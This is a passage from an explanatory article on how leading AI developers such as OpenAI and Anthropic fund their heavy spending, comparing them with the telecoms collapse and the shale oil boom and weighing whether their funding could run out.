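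Suppliers had lent heavily to their own customers. The equipment maker Lucent, for example, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone and internet company. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Global Crossing and WorldCom followed in 2002. That July, Michael Powell, the chairman of the US telecoms regulator, told the Senate that the sector had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years. Investors had funded the losses for about five years.

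Shale oil producers lasted longer. A shale well often loses more than half its output in its first year, so a company has to keep drilling just to maintain production, much as an AI developer has to keep replacing its models. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that more than 190 US shale companies had gone bankrupt since 2010 and that the industry had burned about $300 billion of cash. OpenAI alone expects to burn nearly that much in five years.

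Customers bought the oil, and US crude production more than doubled between 2010 and 2019. Investors supplied new money even after the oil price fell by about three-quarters between mid-2014 and early 2016. Toward the end of the decade, many investors wanted dividends instead of more drilling, and the price crash of 2020 put some of the weakest producers out of business. The survivors then drilled less and began to generate cash.

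Rapid growth in use didn't protect investors in telecoms or shale, because it attracted too much capacity. AI developers also face fixed contracts and falling prices. Anthropic is in a much safer position than a typical telecoms start-up, since it has little debt relative to its cash and its operations already bring in more cash than they use. OpenAI looks more like the shale producers, with a popular product and a recurring need for new money.

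AI chips are worth less in a bankruptcy than fiber-optic cable was. Cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic twenty years later, but a chip loses much of its commercial value within a few years as better ones arrive, so a lender that repossessed a data center would have less time to get its money back.

### Whether the money will run out

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* projected in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) would together have received almost $800 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of all US venture capital. On the same trend, they would need more than the whole world's wealth by 2033. Heninger called the extrapolation reckless and concluded only that such growth couldn't continue unless AI created a great deal of new wealth.

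Anthropic has since received about $259 billion, eight months before it was projected to reach $270 billion. The limit on venture capital turned out to matter little, because Anthropic could sell shares to the public. Heninger put the US stock market at $62.2 trillion, and Anthropic's November sale came to about 0.2% of that.

The projection also assumed that companies spend most of the capital they receive. Anthropic hadn't, so the amount it raised was a poor indication of how much it needed.

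A better reason to expect a funding crisis is that the sources of money would probably fail together. If a leading developer's revenue fell, equity investors would lower their valuations, suppliers could withhold money tied to milestones, and banks would worry about data centers whose only tenant was an AI company. They would all be reacting to the same news, so a company with five kinds of funding is less diversified than it looks. This happened in the telecoms collapse, when suppliers, lenders and shareholders all pulled back within about a year.

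Growing cash flow is the main argument on the other side. Anthropic needs its revenue to roughly double from its third-quarter rate to pay its bills through 2030, and it can use savings if that takes longer. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes tested a case in which the company spends more than $600 billion on computing before 2031 and revenue doesn't keep up. In that case, according to MarketWatch, his valuation of Anthropic falls about 11%, from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion. Anthropic could still raise large sums at that valuation.

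This argument is convincing for Anthropic but much weaker for OpenAI, whose cash burn rose more than fivefold in 2026 while its revenue grew less than threefold. OpenAI forecasts that the burn will fall in 2027, but its forecast for 2026 was $20 billion too low. If investors lost patience, OpenAI would have to cut research, sell at a much lower valuation or find a larger company to support it. Microsoft would have strong reasons to help because it is a part-owner and a supplier.
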